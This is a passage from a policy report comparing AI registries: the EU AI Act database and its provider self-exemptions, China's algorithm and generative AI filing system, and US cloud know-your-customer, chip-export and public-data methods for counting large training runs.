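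Systems that help run critical infrastructure go on national lists instead. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe them as safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 49 covers these lists in one sentence, which doesn't specify what an entry must contain or who may read it. The lists could therefore differ as much as Europe's lists of critical companies do, and they may be just as late. The article also has no separate rule for infrastructure systems whose providers have claimed the exemption, so read literally, it requires a provider to enter an exempt system in the public EU database and a high-risk one on a national list.

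### What an entry contains

Police, migration and border systems go into a closed section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The table shows what providers must enter after the 2026 amendments.

| Information | High-risk system | High-risk police or migration system | Exempt system | Exempt police or migration system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
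| Name and purpose of the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status, such as on sale or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member states where it is available | Yes | Yes | No, since 2026 | No, since 2026 |
| Data it uses and how it works | Yes | No | No | No |
| Declaration that it meets the Act's requirements | Yes | No | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Condition that justifies the exemption | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes | No |
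| Reasons why the condition applies | Not applicable | Not applicable | No, since 2026 | No |

Secrecy is easy to defend for some police tools, because a public description could help people evade them. But the risk of evasion doesn't explain why entries are also shorter in the closed section, which only officials can read. For example, a supervisor who looks up an exempt police system won't find which condition the provider relied on for the exemption.

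Public bodies that register their use of a system include summaries of two assessments, one of its effects on fundamental rights and one of data protection. Police and migration authorities leave out both summaries.

Providers and public bodies enter the data themselves, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*, the current text of the article that sets up the database. Neither Article 49 nor Article 71 requires an official to check an entry before it appears. In every area except biometrics, the provider also assesses its own system against the Act's requirements, without an outside assessor. Much of the database will therefore consist of companies' claims about their own products, which may be mistaken or misleading.

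### Providers that exempt themselves

This reliance on providers matters most under Article 6(3), which lets a provider decide that a system intended for a use in Annex III isn't high-risk after all. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

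1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work, can't qualify for the exemption. Software that copies qualifications from CVs into a table might qualify, but software that scores the applicants would not. A program that sorts CVs into piles for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its provider might call this preparatory work, but the recruiter may never read the CVs in the last pile.

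A provider has an interest in judging its own system exempt, because an exempt system escapes the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. California's agencies also judged their own systems, and at first none reported a high-risk one. Clear guidance would help honest providers. The Act required final guidelines by February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft in May, according to *European Commission launches public consultation on classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice on a Portuguese government website.

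A provider that claims the exemption must still register the system, so every new system for these uses should have an entry somewhere. An inspector who finds a new recruitment tool on sale with no entry has reason to suspect a breach. Without this duty, the inspector couldn't tell whether the provider had carefully considered the exemption or was unaware of the Act's requirements.

The provider must also write down its reasoning before it sells the system. National authorities can ask to see this reasoning, but only if they know the product exists. Public entries also let others help find mistakes. If one company registers its CV software as high-risk and a rival claims the exemption for a similar product, a job applicant or the first company could ask the authorities to look into it.

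### The attempt to delete the duty

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) described the change as a way to reduce the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks.

This has some merit. If providers apply the exemption correctly, the entries will describe software that rarely harms anyone, and thousands of them could make the database less useful, as entries for petting zoos did in the American asset database. But exempt systems have their own form, so a search page could easily separate them from high-risk ones. The form was also short and mostly asked for facts that the provider had to know or record anyway.

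The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between 297.2 and 433.2 million euros. That range covers the whole package, including lighter documentation for medium-sized companies, so it doesn't show what this deletion alone would have saved. The Commission prepared no impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as technical.

It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the proposal didn't alter which systems the Act regulates or the requirements they must meet. That reasoning is formally correct, but the expectation depends on providers claiming the exemption only when they are entitled to it. Registration was one of the few ways for outsiders to notice when a provider had claimed it wrongly.

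Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, kept the duty to register these systems. The recitals of the resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To reduce the burden, however, the lawmakers removed two of the form's nine fields.

One of the removed fields was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The public will see that a provider relied on, say, the condition about preparatory work, but not why it thought the condition applied. Removing the field saved providers very little work, because they still have to document the full assessment and could have taken a few sentences from it. Officials can request that document, but the registration rules don't give journalists or rejected job applicants the same right.

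The other was the list of member states where the system is available. This was more of a real burden, since a company selling software online would have had to update its entry whenever it entered a new country. But without the list, a national authority can no longer search for the exempt systems on its own market, and will have to go through entries from across the EU or ask the providers.

### Late standards, late authorities

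The same law postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have applied. The European Union says it postponed them mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late.

If a provider follows an official European standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the provider has to work out what a general requirement means for its product. Providers of biometric systems must also hire an approved outside assessor where no standard or substitute specification exists. National authorities have to approve those assessors, and some countries had been slow to set up the authorities, so a biometrics company could have had no standard to follow and nobody to assess its system.

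These delays affected registration because the form requires a copy of the declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers couldn't complete their entries until they had finished their assessments.

The Commission had proposed to link the starting date to when standards and other guidance became available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers delay the rules further. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This change has little effect on the database because these systems need an entry only if they also appear in Annex III.

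The amending law postponed Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, but left the starting date of Articles 49 and 71 at 2 August 2026. The duty to register is therefore formally in force already. But a provider can hardly have to register a high-risk system before the law classifies any system as high-risk, so filing will presumably start in December 2027.

Lawmakers could have opened the database without waiting for the delayed rules. An entry for an exempt system requires no standard, certificate or assessor. The EU could have asked all providers in the listed areas for a similar short entry in August 2026 and added the declarations later. Without final guidelines, some providers would have misclassified their systems and had to file again. But the new national authorities would have started with a rough count of the systems they had to supervise and the providers claiming the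 exemption.

### Systems that are already on sale

The postponement will also leave more systems out of the database permanently, or at least for years. High-risk systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 fall under the new rules only if their design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, a system qualifies for this exemption if even one unit is on the market by then. A company that sells a single copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version after the deadline without registering it.

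The provider of such a system therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes. Few software companies can go long without changing a product, so many older systems may eventually need an entry, depending largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Until older systems disappear, an inspector who finds a product without an entry will first have to find out when it went on sale.

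### A database full of test entries

The European Commission has built at least a working trial version of the database. In late August 2026, the website was labelled "POC", presumably short for proof of concept. Visitors could search and filter the entries, and the Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 products.

Many of these products are clearly or probably fictional. A provider called "High Risk Test CY" described the information its system uses as "TESTING DATA". A crop-monitoring tool appeared under essential services and a medical diagnosis tool under employment. The European Commission's *Providers* page listed 18 providers, one of which gave Google's home page as its website. Others gave the websites of Spanish and Maltese government bodies, which suggests national officials helped with the testing.

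The European Commission's *Deployments* page listed 22 uses by public bodies. Of the first 15, 11 were dated 18 June 2026. Several paired a city or police force with an education product called VisionAI 3000, so they are not evidence that those bodies use such a system.

The crop monitor and diagnosis tool are in the wrong categories, which suggests that the form accepts any category a provider selects, at least in this version. It is unclear whether the Commission has since opened the database for real entries.

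## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI services

In late August 2026 the EU's database still held test entries. By 31 October, China's lists of generative AI services (which produce text, images, sound or video) had 2,200 entries. According to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on them. Officials call the procedure *beian*, or putting something on record, and used it in other fields long before applying it to AI.

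### Two duties and a lighter procedure

The older filing duty dates from March 2022, when China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect. They cover algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, search or filter content, or make scheduling decisions such as assigning deliveries. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". In practice this covers nearly any service that gives the public information, according to the lawyers Wang and Yang in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*. Further rules in January 2023 dealt with synthetic images, voices and video. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that companies that only supply the technology to others must also file under these rules.

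The newer duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Generative services with the same two properties need a security assessment as well as a filing. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes how this grew into a separate procedure, in which officials examine the model and its training data. A single chatbot may need both filings.

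A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure, called registration, if the product calls the model directly.

| | Algorithm filing | Filing of a generative AI service | Registration of an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry covers | An algorithm used in an online service | A generative service and the model behind it | A product or function that calls a filed model |
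| Who handles it | The CAC's online system | Provincial office, then the CAC | Local office |
| Security review | Company's self-assessment and a procedural check | Full assessment report and official tests | No assessment report |
| Latest count | 5,822 (November 2025) | 1,245 (October 2026) | 955 (October 2026) |

### How a chatbot gets its number

A Guangzhou government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for a company in Guangdong province that wants to launch its own model:

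1. The company contacts the provincial internet office and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and prepares test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or the model and submits them again.
4. The provincial office sends the case to the CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time.
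5. The CAC issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

Besides the assessment report, the company submits its service agreement, its privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its additional content screening, so officials can see what the model produces when part of the filtering is off.

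It is harder to tell how well officials use this access. Pi and colleagues could not observe the checks and doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. The review uses a 2025 national safety standard as its benchmark. In a note to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Georgetown University's research centre CSET questions whether officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

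There is little evidence on how long a filing takes. ToolNavs, a website that lists AI tools, gives a range of three to six months but is a weak source. Apple completed the filing for its phone AI in July 2026, as did Huawei, Samsung and four other brands for theirs. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* says Apple had fallen behind in China because its users had waited so long, but doesn't blame the regulator for the wait.

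In practice, companies wait for a number before launching a service, but the legal basis for making them wait is less clear. The 2022 rules require filing within ten working days after a service starts, and the 2023 Measures refer back to those rules. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing with local offices. They still describe launching without a number as illegal, and companies have good reason to treat it that way.

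Companies must report changes to a filing within ten working days and, if they close a recommendation service, cancel its filing within 20. The public sees little of what they submit. For each algorithm, the CAC publishes the name, category, purpose, company, product and filing number. It releases these lists as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search them has to combine the files first. The first list of generative services gave only the model's name, the company, its territory and the filing number, according to DataGuidance. A public application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

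### The count from 2023 to 2026

The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The end-of-2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗* for April, TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for June, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) for August.

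| Date | Generative services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| August 2024 | 188 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are running totals. Since April 2026, each total has equalled the previous one plus new entries, with nothing subtracted for services that have closed. The CAC is therefore counting completed filings, and some of the services may no longer exist. ABC Color also cautions that the figures don't match the number of models or companies.

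Filings and registrations sped up in the spring of 2026. In the first four months of the year, 120 services completed filing, and after that about 120 did so every two months. Registrations rose from 95 in those four months to 224 in September and October alone. The CAC had started a national campaign against unfiled and unregistered AI products in April, so enforcement may have brought in companies that had ignored the rules. New products were also appearing quickly, and the totals don't show how much of the increase came from each cause.

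The algorithm list is larger and more varied. Pi and colleagues counted 3,787 organisations behind its 5,822 entries, and 76 percent of those organisations had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had 33 entries and ByteDance 23. Generative AI accounted for about 87 percent of the list, including algorithms that companies supply to other businesses. Even short entries can therefore show who is active in an industry and how fast it is growing. DeepSeek first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before it released the model that made it famous, but its name would have meant little to most readers of the list at the time.

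### Why companies file

The 2022 rules set small fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the accounting firm PwC (2023) notes that the final generative AI rules dropped the fines in the draft. Officials can still suspend a service. Pi and colleagues report that companies without a filing may be unable to launch or may have to take their product down, and that in extreme cases the people responsible may face criminal charges.

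App stores do much of the checking. On the regulator's instructions, some have removed apps that broke the rules and now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new app. A company that wants to reach Chinese customers through their phones can't easily avoid this check, even if officials don't know the company exists. China has thus put into practice much of what Hadfield and her co-authors proposed when they called for a ban on unregistered models. New York's register, by contrast, relies on a daily fine.

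Business customers also have a reason to check a model's filing status. An application qualifies for the lighter procedure only if its underlying model has completed filing, so a model with a filing number is easier to build on. Mondaq advises companies to keep evidence of that status rather than rely on a salesperson's word.

Some cities also pay companies to file. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine under the 2022 rules. Such payments probably increase the number of filings, but they also give companies a reason to file algorithms that hardly anyone uses. American states may have listed minor sites for a similar reason, in the hope of security grants.

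### Products that stay off the list

The campaigns are evidence that some providers evade filing. An earlier one in 2025 began by targeting unfiled models and AI products that broke other rules. In Shanghai, 15 large platforms searched for such products and for material promoting them. Platforms in the city had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline by June 2025, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, though some may have been removed for breaking rules other than the filing requirement.

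Missing filings and registrations were again a priority in the 2026 campaign. In its first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. At the end of June, the two generative AI lists had a combined 1,586 entries. The 14,000 figure includes products with other faults, such as banned content, so it doesn't measure how many services had failed to file. But it does suggest that the Chinese market has far more AI products than these lists have entries.

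Some of the missing companies had misunderstood the rules. Mondaq describes a business that added a filed model to its own product and assumed that the model's filing covered the product, but local inspectors disagreed. Other companies may exploit the uncertainty. A business that fine-tunes a filed model heavily enough to create its own model needs the full filing, but no published rule sets the threshold. The business could therefore describe its work as a simple connection to someone else's model and avoid the security assessment. The EU has a rough one-third rule for such cases.

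Enforcement probably also differs from place to place, because provincial offices do the first review and local offices handle registrations. Companies may have to meet extra local requirements. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) puts the capital's share of filed models at 30 percent, but this may only reflect how many AI companies are based there. A better test of whether enforcement differs would compare how many unfiled products inspectors find in each province, but the CAC's notices don't give these figures.

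Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, criticises the algorithm rules for unclear limits on what companies must file and weak arrangements for publishing it. Liu also points to a dispute over the legal nature of the filing procedure. A company whose filing fails may therefore not know whether officials have made a decision it can challenge or have only declined to record its documents.

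### Training runs, internal models and exports

None of the three procedures registers training runs themselves. The Guangzhou guide requires information about training data, but its list of required documents doesn't mention training compute. The procedures also have no compute threshold, so a small public chatbot may need a filing while a much larger unreleased model doesn't.

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

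| Activity | Does the 2023 duty to file apply? |
|---|---|
| Training a model that stays unreleased | No |
| Using a model only inside the company | No |
| Offering a model only to users abroad | No |
| Offering a foreign model to the public in mainland China | Yes, if the service has the two properties |

The regulator deliberately narrowed this duty after public comments. Han Kun's comparison of the two versions shows that the April 2023 draft also covered the development of products intended for the public. The final version left out research and internal use, which Han Kun welcomed as a lighter burden on companies still developing their models.

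The 2022 algorithm rules are less clear about services for users abroad. They cover the use of recommendation technology within China to provide online information services, but they don't specify where the users must be. A company that runs a service from Shanghai for customers in Brazil might therefore have to file its algorithm, even though the 2023 Measures would exempt its model.

A list of unreleased models is feasible on a small scale. In May 2026 Peking University used a registration form for campus model projects to ask staff whether they were training a model from scratch or fine-tuning one, whether the project was still in development, and when they expected to release it. The form also covers models that only the developers use. The questions are simple, though a university can require its own staff to answer them much more easily than the CAC could require every laboratory to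 do so.

### Content control and the design of the system

Much of this system exists to control what people can read and write. The day before the 2022 rules took effect, the CAC stressed that it wanted firmer control over companies that can influence public opinion, according to TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022). Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert the state or harms the country's image.

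This purpose determines who has to file, so the developer of a model with no public users doesn't have to, even if the model could help someone design a weapon. The blocked keywords and many of the test questions serve the same purpose. A government concerned with dangerous capabilities would need a different rule for who must file and different tests.

Other parts of the system would work without censorship. A safety regulator could use the filing numbers, the links between applications and models, the deadlines for updates and the checks by app stores. It could also keep the two-stage review but replace the questions about politics with tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some requirements already have little to do with political content. The Measures require steps against discrimination, and the forms include questions about data security and the protection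 of young users.

The CAC has also shown that an existing system can quickly cover new kinds of product. Rules on services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users took effect in July 2026, and the first such service appeared in the figures for September and October.

Content control alone doesn't explain the exemption for research, since the same regulator first proposed to cover the development of public products. The Chinese system works best when a company needs access to the public, because an app store can refuse a product without a filing number. But a duty to report training runs would need a different form of enforcement, since a laboratory that trains a model for its own use doesn't need an app store.

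When services need approval before launch, officials can withhold a filing number because they dislike a service's answers as well as because they find a safety fault. Vague criteria make the two reasons hard to tell apart. A registry that issued a number to every complete filing would limit this power, provided that officials needed separate legal grounds to suspend a model. App stores and business customers would still have a number to check.

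## Counting training runs from outside: cloud providers, chips and public data

A Chinese laboratory that does not release its model needs no app store or filing number, but it still needs chips. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to buy or rent thousands of chips, house them and supply them with power. Landlords, suppliers and local officials keep records of this, so a government or an outside researcher can try to count large training runs without relying on developers to report them.

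### Know your customer

Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. The US government would set a compute threshold and adjust it over time, so that providers reported only frontier developers. It would also tell providers which records to keep, build the expertise to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar.

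*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines whether cloud providers could do this work by verifying a customer's identity, classifying its workload (for example, as training or another use) and accounting for the compute it used. Providers can do much of the identity check with ordinary business records, but the other two checks require some knowledge of what the customer is doing with the chips.

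*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would have made part of this idea compulsory. The bureau published it on January 29, three days after sending its survey to AI developers. The rule combined instructions from two presidents. Trump had ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021, on his last full day in office, to propose identity checks on foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a call for reports on training runs.

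Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses. They would have had to verify this information only for foreign customers and foreign "beneficial owners", meaning people who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or had substantial control over it.

A provider would also have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model that might help with hacking, disinformation or other malicious activity online. Besides the customer's identity, the report would have included:

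- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- its expected start and completion dates;
- the model of AI chip;
- how the customer protected the model's weights, and any thefts or similar incidents in the previous four years.

Because signing a contract could trigger the duty, officials might have learned of a run before it started. A provider couldn't have avoided reporting by not asking questions, since the bureau's definition of "knowledge" included having reason to know and deliberately ignoring the facts. The duty also covered less obvious arrangements, such as an investment in a foreign developer made partly in computing credits.

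The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A provider that failed to report a $100 million contract could have faced a $200 million fine. New York's daily fine for not registering is much smaller.

### What the rule left out

The rule itself set no compute threshold. The bureau planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed, so providers couldn't yet tell which contracts they would have to report.

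The rule also covered only foreign customers. American cloud companies had nothing to report when they rented chips to American laboratories, although many of the leading developers are American. The separate federal duty on developers would have covered those laboratories. The rule did not apply to foreign subsidiaries of American providers either, so a customer could have sought the same company's services through one of them.

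Resellers made it hard to estimate how many companies the rule would affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated between 25 and 1,837. The lower figure covered a core group of providers, and the upper one added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though the bureau conceded that most of them probably didn't resell cloud computing. Foreign resellers would have reported to the American provider, which would have passed the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

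Some commenters on an earlier notice, from 2021, doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get around them. That objection is weaker for large training runs. Someone can rent a single server with a false name and a stolen card, but a customer that wants tens of thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract, and the provider has good commercial reason to find out who will pay. A well-funded front company would still be a problem.

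The law firm Crowell warned in *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* that foreign customers might move to providers elsewhere, because no American ally had announced a similar rule. Egan and Heim had included international agreement in their scheme partly to help it stay effective in the long term. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, for the view that these checks conflict with privacy rules. The bureau said it had tried to make its proposal consistent with privacy law, so that the information would either be unprotected by that law or fall under an exemption.

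The public had until April 29, 2024, to comment on the proposed rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as proposed but not finalised. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports on training runs, but his own 2021 order remained in force. A March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo extended the national emergency that the 2021 order addresses. The identity checks therefore still have a legal basis, but the training reports would need a new one. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal.

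Under Biden's order, no cloud provider had to report a foreign customer's training run, because there was no final rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that the order showed reporting by cloud providers to be feasible in practice.

### What chip-hours can show

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. To calculate training compute with the European Commission's hardware formula, it also needs the chips' utilisation (the share of peak speed they reach), which it knows much less precisely.

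Suppose a customer rents 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 86.4 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the customer uses all of them for one training run, the run's total compute depends on utilisation as follows.

| Utilisation | Training compute in FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 30 percent | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
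| 40 percent | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 50 percent | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

The run crosses the threshold at about 33 percent. A developer's figure could plausibly be higher or lower, so the bill alone isn't enough to tell whether the run was reportable.

Chip-hours are more useful for ruling customers out. Even at the peak speed given above for 16-bit numbers, which no real training run reaches, H100s would need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. The chip is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training, so a provider could safely ignore customers who had rented fewer than about 14 million chip-hours. A run that used more than 140 million would pass 10^26 even at 20 percent utilisation. Officials would need to question only the customers between these two limits, along with any large customers that claimed not to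 be training a model.

The last group could be big. The same chips can train a model, answer users' questions or run thousands of small experiments, and the invoice may look the same for all three. The bureau says that cloud customers typically control the operating system and the software. Some customers rent whole, unshared machines, so the provider can observe even less. The provider can still measure power use and network traffic, and a steady load across thousands of closely connected chips looks more like training than like a chatbot whose use drops at night. But a common measure of chip activity shows only the share of time a chip was working, not how many useful operations it performed. If the provider has to ask the customer for utilisation figures, officials must again rely on the developer's word.

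*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's compute from allocation logs, billing records and usage data, check the result against the chip-hours they billed, and report the totals to the Bureau of Industry and Security twice a year. The comparison with billing would make it harder to leave a customer out, since the provider would also have to hide the income. But a six-month total doesn't show how many training runs a customer did, and a 90-day run could finish before the report that covered it was due.

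Closer monitoring would bring other problems. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considers automated checks of what selected customers do, with technical privacy protections, but questions whether monitoring at the required scale would be legal or commercially viable. It also considers looking for people who use unusual amounts of compute to run finished models, for example to find weaknesses in software. This works only if harmful use takes far more compute than ordinary use, which may stop being true as ordinary customers use more.

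### Split runs and private data centres

A developer can also divide its work between providers. If the run in the table reached 50 percent utilisation and the developer split it equally between two companies, each would see about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. Splitting the main run this way is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slower. But a developer could easily do the main run with one provider and the later fine-tuning with another.

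*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore concludes that providers would probably need a platform for sharing information. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models or have invested in companies that do, so a shared platform could show them a rival's training plans. A government office could avoid this by receiving every report itself and adding up the totals. The office would need to recognise when two customers belonged to the same company, and the ownership details in the 2024 proposal could help with that.

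None of this works for a developer that trains in its own data centre, because no cloud provider is involved. Google and Meta, among others, own much of the hardware they use. The federal rule of 2024 would have covered such developers by requiring owners to report their large clusters, but it never took effect either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the rules it examined included no independent technical means of checking whether developers had disclosed all their relevant runs or reported the right amount of compute.

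### The chip export rule of November 2026

The United States has since used its export controls to address cloud customers again. The controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in a third country. In January 2026 a chip export rule in the Federal Register required recipients to have strict know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. On November 16 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a much broader rule, which took effect three days later.

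According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a company headquartered in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a measure of chip speed that export officials use. The limit applies to one site or to several linked sites combined, and it also covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies.

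The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 50 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations and about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. A limit this low would cover any restricted company that rented enough chips in one place for a frontier run, and many others that weren't planning one.

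Export officials don't have to find these customers, because the bureau expects a supplier to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to provide it, much as a Chinese app developer has a reason to get a filing number. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later starts using covered chips to serve a restricted company on this scale.

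Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not entitle them to. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies can avoid that requirement for their own sites by reporting monthly.

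These records could help someone compile a list of large foreign computing customers, but the rule doesn't create one. Much of the information will stay in suppliers' files, and the government will mainly see licence applications and the monthly reports. None of these documents has to describe a training run, and a customer from an unrestricted country can rent any number of chips without a licence under this provision. Malaysia may produce a more general count, since its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use.

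The rule may also face a legal challenge, in which opponents could cite two of the bureau's earlier positions. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

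### Lists built from public evidence

Researchers outside government have compiled the most complete public lists of large AI models and the hardware behind them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains separate databases of models, computing clusters and data centres. It gathers entries from sources such as scientific papers, company announcements and news reports, and nobody is required to submit information to it.

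If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, or the chips it used and for how long, Epoch can estimate the training compute with the same formulas as the European Commission. Otherwise it relies on less direct evidence, such as the size of the developer's cluster or the model's performance compared with others. Epoch labels each estimate "confident" if the true figure should be within a factor of about three, "likely" if within a factor of ten and "speculative" if within a factor of about thirty.

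These margins can leave it unclear whether a model passes a legal threshold. If Epoch were confident in an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. The model would almost certainly need an entry under the EU's rules, but nobody could tell from the estimate whether it passed the American threshold. If the same estimate were only "likely", the model might fall below both thresholds. A regulator could use such a list to decide whom to question, but would need better evidence to impose a fine.

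Data centres are easier to observe than training runs because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Building and environmental permits may describe backup generators and electrical equipment, and satellite images show construction and cooling units. A researcher can use these to estimate a site's power supply, and then the number of chips. For example, a hypothetical 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 H100s if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

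At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 41 days, so the site could complete at most eight runs of that size in a year. It might complete none if the company used the chips to serve its customers. Chip counts can set an upper limit on the number of large runs, but they can't show how many took place.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the cluster data, estimates that this careful public list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total AI supercomputer performance in March 2025.

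However, this list includes an estimate of how much it covers, which hardly any of the government lists do. This is possible because a few companies make most of the world's AI chips, and their sales give a rough idea of the total. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the AI systems that government departments use.

The dataset may cover a larger share of the clusters that matter most for a registry than of total computing performance. Many of the missing chips may be in clusters too small for a frontier run, and the largest sites are harder to miss because they attract journalists and local protests and involve requests for planning permission. The overall coverage figure isn't enough to confirm this.

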